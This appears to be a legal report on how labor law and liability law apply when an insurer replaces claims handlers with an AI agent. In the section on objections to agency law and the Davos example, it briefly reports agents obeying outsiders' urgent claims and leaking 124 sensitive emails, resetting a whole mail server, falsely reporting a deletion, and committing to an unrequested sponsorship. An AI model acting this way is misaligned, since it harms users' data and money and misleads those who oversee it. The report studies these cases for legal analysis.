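Ordinary sales taxes already apply to some AI agents. The insurer would owe $60,000 a year in Texas sales tax, more than the House bill would add at its starting rate.

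## Labor law when an agent takes over work

The insurer owes the AI agent nothing under labor law, because US statutes on wages, unions and discrimination protect only people. It has duties to the 50 handlers who lose their jobs. Most of these duties are the same whether the work goes to software, to another company or to nobody. A few newer rules apply specifically to AI and either require employers to disclose its use or reserve certain jobs for humans.

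### Why an AI agent is not an employee

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage statute, defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer". Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work, uses almost the same words. An AI agent does not meet these definitions because it is not an "individual", so the question courts have spent decades on, when a person is "employed", does not arise. The Supreme Court held in 2012, in a case under a torture statute, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law.

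The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main statute on unions, defines "employee" more vaguely. But it gives employees the right to organize so that they can bargain over their pay and working conditions, and an AI agent has no pay or working conditions to bargain over.

When the insurer cuts the 50 jobs, the employer's duties described earlier, such as overtime pay and medical leave, no longer apply to that work. One of those duties, protection against retaliation, also helps people outside the company. The law often bars an insurer from firing a claims handler who reports that the company is unlawfully denying claims, but the insurer can reconfigure an AI agent that flags the same problem.

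The cut also weakens legal protections for the employees who stay, because many labor statutes apply only to employers above a certain size. The insurer's headcount falls from 120 to 70. The federal law on layoff notice covers employers with at least 100 full-time employees, so it would not require notice if the insurer later dismissed the other 70. Title VII's cap on certain discrimination damages would eventually fall from $100,000 to $50,000 per person. Lawmakers could count AI agents toward these thresholds, but they would have to decide whether a subscription that processes 24,000 claims a year counts as one employee or 50.

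### Layoff notice

The 1988 *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act; 2024 compilation) requires employers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. A mass layoff usually means that at least 50 full-time employees, making up at least 33% of those at one site, lose their jobs within 30 days. Government employers are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, so a federal agency that replaces its claims staff with an agent owes no notice under the Act.

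The insurer must give notice if it cuts 50 of its 120 jobs, but not if it cuts 49. Keeping the fiftieth handler for another three months costs about $18,000, far less than the 60 days of pay and benefits for the other 49, which comes to about $580,000.

The Act makes it harder to avoid giving notice by splitting up layoffs. It adds together smaller layoffs within any 90-day period unless the employer shows that they had separate causes, according to guidance from the State of Oregon. An insurer that dismisses 25 handlers in January and 25 in March to replace them with the same agent has broken the law if it gave no notice. It probably hasn't broken the law if it waits until June to dismiss the second group. Handlers who resign, retire or joined less than six months ago don't count toward the threshold of 50.

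An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). For the 50 handlers, that comes to about $590,000. The insurer would have paid roughly the same during a proper notice period, but it would also have received two more months of the handlers' work. Payroll records usually contain the evidence of a breach. An employer can sometimes give less notice because of business circumstances it could not reasonably foresee, but that excuse is hard to believe when the insurer signed a contract for the agent six months earlier.

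The Act also covers the shutdown of an operating unit within a site if at least 50 people lose their jobs, even if they make up less than 33% of the workforce there. Labor Department rules count a unit as shut down when its work has effectively stopped, even if a few employees remain. If an insurer with 400 people at one site replaced 50 handlers with an agent, the handlers could argue that their unit's work had stopped, and the insurer could answer that the agent was still doing it.

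### State rules that ask about AI

The WARN Act does not require an employer to mention AI, but some states do. The table shows how three laws apply to the insurer's 120 employees.

| Law | Smallest layoff that requires notice | Length of notice | What the employer must disclose about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 50 | 60 days | Nothing |
| New York | 40 | 90 days | Whether automation contributed, and which technology |
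| California, as amended in 2026 | 50 | 60 days | Which jobs and tasks it replaced, and the type of system |

New York's lower threshold is 25 full-time employees if they make up at least 33% of the site's workforce. In March 2025, the state added a mandatory question to its notice form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). A little more than a year later, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

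Employers' public statements about AI differ from their notices to the state. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of all cuts it recorded. Insurers were among the companies citing AI in November. These figures are national, so they don't prove that any New York employer answered falsely, but it would be surprising if automation had contributed to none of the New York layoffs. The state would need internal documents to show that an employer had left AI out of its notice.

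California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires a more detailed notice when AI or other automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part". Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, the insurer would have to put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice and list the tasks the agent will take over. The state will publish summaries of these notices. The text sets no start date, so the law should take effect on January 1, 2027, although Giella gives July 2027.

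Earlier versions of the California bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice, let handlers bid first on the employer's other jobs, and report when AI led them to stop hiring for a position, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The final law only requires a state agency to study hiring and report by 2028. It does not change the existing thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An insurer that cuts 49 jobs in California still does not have to give notice, and one that replaces handlers with AI as they leave has nothing to disclose. It is unclear what an employer would pay for giving notice on time without mentioning AI's role.

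Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to address in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI. A broader New York bill would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. Its supporters were still waiting for the governor to sign it in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

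Congress has not passed a similar rule. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the reporting bill mentioned earlier, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The Department of Labor would publish the results. Osmonbekov reports that the Senate's tracking bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would also improve the official forecasts of which occupations automation will affect. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Like New York's checkbox, they would depend on employers to identify AI as the cause.

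### Choosing who leaves

The insurer must also choose which 50 of its 60 handlers to dismiss. If it keeps the ten youngest, the older handlers it dismisses may sue for age discrimination. Federal law does not require severance pay, but employers often offer it in return for a promise not to sue. In a group layoff, workers aged 40 or over must get 45 days to consider such an offer, along with a list of the job titles and ages of those selected for dismissal and those kept. A pattern in the listed ages is often the first sign of discrimination.

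The insurer might let software rank the handlers. From July 1, 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone, and a human must check the result using information from outside the system (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026). EU data protection law and newer rules also govern automated management decisions (OnLabor, *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union*, 2026). Discrimination by such software can expose both the employer and its vendor to claims, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about a hiring tool. None of these rules prevents a human manager from deciding to replace all 50 handlers.

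### Bargaining with a union

Under the NLRA, an employer must bargain in good faith with its employees' union over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most employers that deploy AI agents have no union to bargain with.

If the handlers do have a union, the insurer would almost certainly have to bargain over the effects of the layoff, such as severance pay and retraining. It may also have to bargain over the decision to use the agent, depending mainly on which of two Supreme Court cases that decision resembles.

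In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its unionized maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work more cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained with the union first. The company's basic operation had not changed, and it wanted to cut labor costs, which a union can help do by accepting lower pay or different working practices.

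In the second case, *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed its employees there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of this decision but not over the decision itself. An employer must bargain over this kind of decision only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The union had no control over the fee, so bargaining was unlikely to solve the problem.

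The insurer's plan looks more like *Fibreboard*. The same policyholders send in the same claims, and the insurer's own calculations show that it wants to save $3.0 million in wages. But the contractor in *Fibreboard* employed people under similar working conditions, and the Court limited its ruling to that kind of subcontracting. The union would therefore argue that the agent is like a contractor's worker, while the insurer would call it a new machine.

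Calling the agent a machine might not free an employer from the duty to bargain. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court expressed no view on automation. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the NLRA, had already ruled in two cases that employers had to bargain before automating printing work. Because those rulings came before *First National Maintenance*, they are weaker support than they once were.

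The insurer would have a better case if it were also changing its business, for example by replacing ordinary storm insurance with policies that pay a fixed amount whenever the wind exceeds a certain speed. Nobody would need to assess the damage, so most claims handling would disappear. Many real deployments will both cut costs and change the service, and neither Supreme Court case explains how to treat a mixed motive. Timing can help a court judge the motive. A federal appeals court once rejected a cinema company's claim that new technology had made its projectionists unnecessary, because the company had installed the technology years before it dismissed them. The court concluded that the company wanted to save on wages.

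The insurer could also argue that bargaining would be pointless. The NLRB allows a company that relocates work to show that the union could not have offered enough savings to change the decision. If the same test applied to AI, the handlers would have to reduce their cost by almost two thirds to match the agent. This argument gets stronger as agents get cheaper, so the duty to bargain could be weakest where AI threatens jobs the most.

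Failing to bargain over a decision can lead to a much larger remedy than failing to bargain only over its effects. In *Fibreboard*, the company had to reopen its maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay. For the insurer, back pay could reach $3.0 million a year. If it fails only to bargain over effects, the usual minimum is two weeks' pay, or about $115,000 for the 50 handlers. The NLRB still enforces the duty to bargain over effects. In April 2026, it ruled that a steel company could shut down its business but had violated the law by not bargaining over the effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

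Even under full bargaining, if the two sides negotiate in good faith and reach a deadlock, the employer can generally install the agent without the union's consent, unless the union contract forbids it. An employer breaches its duty to bargain if it announces the agent as a finished decision or installs it while talks are still going on. If the insurer signed a contract with the developer before its first meeting with the union, that would be strong evidence of a breach.

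Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chair who now advises employers, warns them in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026) not to rely on a union contract's general management-rights clause to introduce AI, as many believe they can. Under the Board's current standard, a union gives up its right to bargain only if the contract waives it clearly and unmistakably, and few contracts mention AI. Kaplan says that even with a specific AI clause, the employer still has a duty to bargain over the effects of introducing AI.

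That standard may not last. The Board's new Republican majority has begun to reverse earlier decisions, starting with one on workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions*, an article by the union UE, cites a count of 28 decisions that Republican members have said they would revisit, including some on bargaining duties. During President Trump's first term, the Board let employers rely on more general contract language.

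Neither the NLRB nor a court appears to have decided whether an employer must bargain before replacing people with AI. In the closest dispute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge on May 19, 2025, against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*, according to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*. James Earl Jones, the original actor, had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice. SAG-AFTRA objected that the company had given no notice and had not bargained before replacing the work of other actors who used to imitate that voice in games. The charge resembles *Fibreboard* because the character and the game stayed the same while a different supplier provided the voice.

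Some unions have instead negotiated protections against automation in their contracts. Las Vegas hospitality workers won extra severance pay for layoffs caused by technology, and dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts won a ban on fully automated equipment. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the labor movement, argues that Congress should make it easier for more workers to negotiate such terms.

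### German works councils and Chinese courts

German employees can have a say without a union by electing a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace except senior managers. An employer must inform the council about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on jobs with it. If the council needs to assess the system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's cost.

If the insurer were in Germany, it would have to notify the employment agency and consult the works council before dismissing as few as 12 of its 120 employees within 30 days. It would also have to try to agree with the council on whether and how to cut the jobs. The council cannot ultimately block the agent, but it can demand a "social plan" that compensates the people who lose their jobs. If talks fail, an arbitration panel can impose one. A common formula is half a month's pay for each year of service. For 50 handlers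 with ten years' service and pay of €5,000 a month, this would cost €1.25 million.

The works council must also hear the reasons for each dismissal, and a dismissal without that hearing is void. Employers who skip this step often lose in court even if they had a good reason to cut the job.

The council has more power over surveillance of the remaining handlers, because employers need its consent for technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court allowed a company to let employees use ChatGPT through private accounts without this consent, since the company could not see how they used them. The insurer would probably need consent for its claims agent, because the agent would log how often each handler overruled it. The tests with planted errors described earlier would raise the same issue.

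Chinese law makes it harder to dismiss an individual employee because of AI. An employer may end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In a case Beijing authorities published in December 2025, a company dismissed a map-data worker after automating the work. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an outside event, so the dismissal was unlawful. A Hangzhou court reached a similar result in 2026 for an employee who had refused a job at much lower pay after AI took over his work.

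These rulings do not ban layoffs caused by AI. A separate provision allows large layoffs after a major technological innovation, if the employer has first tried changing the employees' contracts and follows the required procedure. Normal severance is about one month's pay per year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully generally owes twice that, or about 20 months' pay for a worker with ten years' service. Under the US WARN Act, the same worker would get at most 60 days' pay, and nothing if the employer gave proper notice.

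### Jobs and titles reserved for humans

Professional licensing has long reserved some jobs for people, since software cannot hold a nursing or law license. Newer laws make this explicit. In 2025, Oregon barred nonhumans, including AI systems, from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". The rule keeps patients from being misled but does little to protect nurses' jobs, because a hospital can still have an AI agent answer patients' questions under another title.

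Illinois went further in 2025 by banning AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but the system may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A company might try to avoid the law by calling its product a wellness coach, so an investigator would look at what the product tells users who describe symptoms.

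California enacted several such laws in September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which backed them, gives this account:

- public school employees and contractors must be people;
- California State University may not replace faculty with AI;
- licensed professionals must make the decisions in clinical care;
- businesses must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

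California barred lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

A rule that requires a human may preserve few jobs. A school could keep one teacher to oversee lessons that an AI system gives to 200 pupils. The customer service rule guarantees some work, but the amount depends on how often people ask for a human. If each conversation takes 20 minutes, the insurer's ten handlers can manage 240 in an eight-hour day. That is enough on a normal day, but if 500 policyholders called after a storm, telephone records would show waits far beyond 15 minutes.

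Rules that require a person to make a decision are easier to evade. Since 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision by a health insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer can comply on paper by having a doctor approve whatever the agent recommends. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in a system that flagged claims for denial. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. The time between opening a file and signing the denial is good evidence of whether a person really made the decision.

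### Synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the film and television studios treats AI as a competitor for union members' work. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that looks like a real actor but is not recognizable as a particular person. A producer that wants to use one in a human role that a union actor would otherwise have played must notify the union and bargain over what, if anything, to pay. The contract does not ban the replacement, but it does settle whether the producer must bargain, a question that *Fibreboard* leaves open for employers of claims handlers.

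The rules are stricter for a digital replica, which imitates a real actor. The producer needs the actor's consent. If the producer made the replica with the actor's participation while employing them on the film, it must generally pay for the days the actor would have needed to perform the same scenes in person. This payment resembles a wage for work done by software, but it goes to the actor. A similar rule would not help the claims handlers much, because the agent does not imitate any particular handler.

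A producer breaches these terms by using a synthetic performer without telling the union. The public can sometimes notice, as players did with the voice in *Fortnite*, but an invented face in the background of a scene is much harder to notice. The union can compare the finished film with the payroll and look for speaking roles that nobody was paid to play. A New York law signed in December 2025 also requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers to the public, with a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Those penalties are small compared with the cost of hiring actors for a large campaign.

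## When the deployer pays for the agent's harm

With 50 handlers gone, the AI agent answers most policyholders' questions. Suppose a city-owned tree falls on a policyholder's house in a storm. Her policy doesn't cover $40,000 of the damage, but she can claim that amount from the city if she notifies it within six months. She asks the agent whether this deadline applies while her insurance claim is open, and the agent tells her it does not. She waits past the deadline, and the city rejects her claim.

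If the insurer had set the deadline itself, a court could stop the insurer from enforcing it. But the insurer has no power over the city's deadline, so the policyholder has to sue the insurer for the $40,000. Her most likely claim is negligent misrepresentation. She must show that she received false information in the course of business, that she was justified in relying on it, that it cost her money, and that someone failed to take reasonable care. (The example assumes a state that allows such claims against insurers, which not every state does.)

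Under worker treatment, the insurer is liable for harm caused by the agent's answer if that answer fell below the standard of a careful claims handler, but under tool treatment it is liable only if the insurer itself was careless.

### The claim under worker treatment

If a human handler had given the answer, a court would compare it with what a reasonably careful handler would have said. A careful handler would have looked up the deadline or declined to answer, so the one who gave this answer would be negligent.

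The court would then decide whether the handler was acting within the scope of the job. Answering a policyholder's question about storm damage clearly falls within it. The insurer's manual may forbid handlers to give legal advice, but that rarely helps the insurer, because an employee who does the job in a forbidden way is usually still acting within its scope. The insurer would therefore owe the $40,000 under respondeat superior.

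Treating the AI agent as a worker would involve the same two steps. The policyholder would need little more than the transcript of the conversation and the text of the law that sets the deadline.

### The claim under tool treatment

The policyholder has to find fault with something the insurer itself did:

- in choosing the agent, for example by not testing it on old questions with known answers;
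- in configuring it, for example by letting it answer questions about legal deadlines instead of passing them to a person;
- in supervising it, for example by ignoring an earlier complaint about the same mistake.

US courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. If 1,200 policyholders a year ask about deadlines and a handler needs ten minutes to answer each one, the work takes 200 hours and costs $7,200 at $36 an hour.

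If the agent's wrong answers cause a $40,000 loss once every four years, the expected harm is $10,000 a year, and the insurer is negligent because it could have prevented that harm for $7,200. If they cause such a loss only once every ten years, the expected harm is $4,000 a year, so the insurer can reasonably let the agent answer, and the policyholder bears her own loss.

Under worker treatment, the insurer would pay for the harm in both situations. It would still use handlers only in the first, because in the second, paying an average of $4,000 a year in damages is cheaper than spending $7,200 to avoid them. In theory, both treatments lead the insurer to take the same precautions, but they differ in who bears the losses that are too expensive to prevent.

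### When the results differ

| What happened | Worker treatment | Tool treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer tested and monitored the agent well, and the answer was a rare error | The insurer pays | The policyholder bears the loss |
| The insurer ignored earlier complaints about wrong deadlines | The insurer pays | The insurer pays |
| The deadline had changed the day before, and a careful handler would not have known | The policyholder bears the loss | The policyholder bears the loss |
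| The wrong answer was about the policyholder's tax return, not her claim | The insurer may argue that the answer was outside the job | The insurer pays if it should have limited the agent to claims |

Even in the last case, treating the agent as a worker would not necessarily leave the policyholder worse off. Employers are also liable for their own negligence in hiring and supervising people, so she could still argue that the insurer should have restricted the agent to its subject.

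The treatments also differ less if one of the ten remaining handlers approved the agent's answer. The handler is an employee, so the insurer is vicariously liable under existing law if she approved it carelessly.

The cost of proof may matter more than any of these distinctions. To show that the insurer was careless, the policyholder needs the insurer's test results and settings, and probably an expert to explain them. Suppose this costs $25,000 and gives her a 40% chance of winning $40,000. Her expected recovery is $16,000, and in the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so she would expect to lose money by suing. If worker treatment cut the cost to $5,000 and raised her chance to 80%, her expected recovery would be $32,000. Under tool treatment, a careless insurer might never have to pay for losses of this size.

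Treating an AI agent as a worker protects injured people less in some countries. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. This is close to US negligence law, except that the employer has to prove it was careful. A German policyholder would do better to rely on her insurance contract, because section 278 makes each party to a contract responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform it, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

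### Diamantis's employed algorithm

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, supports treating AI systems as workers, but only for liability. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he proposes that an algorithm should count as a corporation's employee if the corporation substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm caused harm, the corporation would be liable as if a human employee had caused it. The rule would apply to both crimes and civil wrongs.

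Diamantis wants to close a loophole in corporate liability law. The law developed when only people could act for a corporation, so a court looks for an employee who did something wrong. When software does the work, there may be no such employee. Diamantis says some corporations have already noticed this and are automating quickly to limit their liability.

In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis also draws on the traditional justification for making employers pay for harm their employees cause. A corporation controls its employees' conduct, benefits from it and is in the best position to correct it. He argues that control and benefit justify holding corporations liable for their algorithms too. His proposal also avoids the difficulties of making algorithms legal persons, such as how to punish one and whether it could sue people.

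The insurer clearly meets the benefit half of the test, since it pays $1.2 million a year for work that used to cost $3.6 million. Control is less clear, because the insurer assigns the claims, sets the payment limit and can switch the agent off, but the developer trains and hosts the model and can replace it overnight. The agent might count as an employee of the insurer, the developer, or both. The same question arises with human workers when a temporary agency sends someone to a client who directs the work, and courts sometimes hold that the agency and the client are both employers.

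A test based on control could also encourage deployers to give up control. If the insurer outsourced its claims processing to a firm that ran its own agent, it would have much less control over the software and a better argument that the agent was not its employee. Read literally, the test also covers the insurer's old claims program, which the insurer completely controlled and benefited from. That reading would change the law for a great deal of ordinary software, though some people would welcome the change because a customer who loses money to a programming bug is no better off than one who loses it to an agent's bad answer.

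### Objections to treating software as an employee

The most detailed criticism of applying agency law to AI is *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers. Their first objection is that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while several companies shape what an AI agent does. One trains the model, another may host it, a third builds the agent around it, and the deployer then gives the agent instructions. Outsiders can also influence the agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. In one experiment the paper describes, agents handed over 124 emails containing medical records and bank details after someone other than their owner claimed the matter was urgent.

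This makes it harder to decide which company should answer for the agent, but it is not a reason to excuse all of them. Con artists also trick human employees, and the employer is still liable if the employee was careless.

Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot perform the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that agency law imposes. Their examples include an agent that reset a whole mail server to delete one email, and another that said it had deleted names that were still in its working memory. The cost of running an agent on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold, so the agent cannot give its user a reliable estimate beforehand.

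But these are mostly duties an agent owes to its principal, and the policyholder is an outsider. An employer must pay for a handler's careless advice even if the handler was also disloyal or disobedient. The examples may help the policyholder in a negligence case, because they are evidence of what a deployer should expect to go wrong.

A third objection is that liability cannot discipline software. Human agents behave well partly because they could lose money, their reputation or their freedom, and an AI agent has none of these. Kolt makes a similar point using the economic theory of the "principal-agent problem", in which an agent knows things the principal does not and may not do what the principal wants. The problem is worse when instructions are open-ended. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which methods are acceptable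 or when the agent should ask for consent. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human employee could match.

But vicarious liability works mainly by putting pressure on the employer. Most claims handlers could not pay $40,000 in damages either, but the doctrine still gives insurers a reason to train them. An insurer can likewise restrict an AI agent, replace it or stop using it. Cheong and colleagues agree that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, though they reject the legal test for when an employee is on the job.

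That test, the scope of employment, depends heavily on human failings and motives. In 1968 a federal appeals court held the US government liable when a drunken Coast Guard sailor opened some valves and flooded a dry dock, because drunken sailors were a foreseeable risk of running a ship, though a truck driver's drunkenness might fall outside the job. AI agents do not get drunk or run personal errands, so they lack the usual signs that an employee was acting outside the job. A court could conclude that everything an AI agent does is part of its job, which would make deployers liable for more of its mistakes than of their employees'.

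The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows what counts as negligence by a machine. Courts can judge a surgeon or a broker because licensing exams, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases have established what competent people do. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks rank models but don't set a minimum standard for acceptable performance.

A court could compare the agent with a human handler. That works for the deadline, which any careful handler would have checked, but less well for a decision no human could have made, such as rejecting a claim after comparing it with 10,000 others in a few seconds. The court could instead compare the agent with other AI agents, but then a mistake that all of them make would not be negligent, and the policyholder would get nothing.

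### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts choose the liability rule based on how the person and the AI system were working together when the harm occurred. Each way of working together has a counterpart in existing law.

| Type of interaction | Human comparison | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person controls every step | An ordinary tool | The maker, if the tool was defective |
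| Joint planning: a person sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom, or the user who controlled or approved the harmful step |
| Joint planning: the system gives advice and a person follows it | A professional who consults an expert | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, or the professional who ignored clear warnings |
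| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | An employee on a frolic | The developer |

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao classifies this as joint planning, because the agent chose the sponsorship as a way to reach Heyneman's goal. His general request would not make him responsible for a five-figure commitment. The companies behind the agent might be liable if they let it agree to payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step.

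To classify a case, a court would check the agent's log to see whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether the act was risky enough to require confirmation. If a company had kept poor or selective logs, the court could assume that the missing parts would have hurt the company's case, which would make it easier for people like the policyholder to prove theirs.

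The insurer's agent was answering questions about storm damage, as the insurer intended, so Yao's test would probably classify the wrong answer as joint planning. The insurer is both the agent's user and the company that set it up. The insurer would be a likely defendant because it let the agent make a statement with legal consequences without requiring anyone to confirm it.

One weakness in the comparison with an independent contractor is that nobody can sue an AI agent. A business that hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's mistakes, but the injured person can still sue the contractor. A policyholder harmed by an agent depends on a court finding another company responsible.

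Yao's rule for autonomous drift is open to Chesterman's objection, because the user would be least likely to pay when the agent acted most independently. For a business deployer, DeMott's refusal to excuse a malfunction as a frolic seems better. The insurer chose to put the agent in contact with policyholders, who had no say in that choice. The developer may well share the blame, but a claim against it depends on product liability law and on whether the developer can pay.

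### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Courts that have ruled on similar disputes have treated what the AI system said or did as the company's own act, and have mostly avoided deciding whether the system resembles an employee.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

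Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

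The tribunal's reasoning treats the chatbot as a tool, but the outcome is close to what treating it as a worker would produce. The tribunal concluded that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although it had heard almost nothing about how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it. If courts infer carelessness from a wrong answer, the policyholder can win without the $25,000 investigation. An insurer that produced good test results might still persuade a court that it had been careful. The ruling also does not bind other courts, even in Canada.

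### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

On May 28, 2026, a German court ruled more strictly in a case about false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to fraud and "subscription traps". The publishers said Google's AI had mixed them up with unrelated companies.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so was responsible only after someone told it about an obvious violation. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected this defense and attributed the statements to Google. The court banned most of the statements the publishers had complained about, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the ban.

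PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarizes the court's reasons. Google's AI wrote the overviews in its own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and people would have no remedy if the law treated the overviews like search results. The first two reasons would also apply to the insurer's agent, because it writes its own answers.

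The ruling is an interim injunction, an order to stop while the dispute continues. German law does not require proof of carelessness for such an order, but it generally does for damages. The ruling therefore supports treating the agent's answer as the insurer's own statement, but it does not establish that a careful insurer must pay the $40,000. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

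### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading US case, job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of applicant-screening software, rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

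Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes "between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". The legal agent here is Workday, a company, so the court did not need to decide whether software can be an agent.

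The court limited its theory to software that takes part in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the court has since used the same distinction to decide who can join the age discrimination claim. The claim covers applicants whom Workday's AI screened, but not those screened only on criteria the employer chose.

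Deployers can also be liable, even though Mobley sued the vendor. The court wrote in its 2024 order that employers cannot avoid discrimination law by delegating hiring to someone else. Many of the claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. These claims do not require proof that anyone was careless or intended to discriminate, so an insurer that hired staff with biased software could be liable no matter how carefully it chose the software.

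On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed most of the newer claims against Workday to proceed, including one that its software rejects applicants for signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also held that Workday's liability under California law does not depend on whether its customers are liable. She described the company as acting "through its algorithmic decision-making tools" (quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The court did not call the tools employees, but it reached a result similar to the one Diamantis wants.

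Rulings on evidence in 2026 were better for Workday. In July, the court decided that Workday did not possess its customers' applicant data, because the data is in separate accounts that Workday cannot freely use. The court also let Workday keep some of its bias tests confidential, because the company's lawyers had used them to give legal advice. A deployer that expects to defend itself with the developer's test results may be unable to get them, which is another reason for the insurer to run its own tests.

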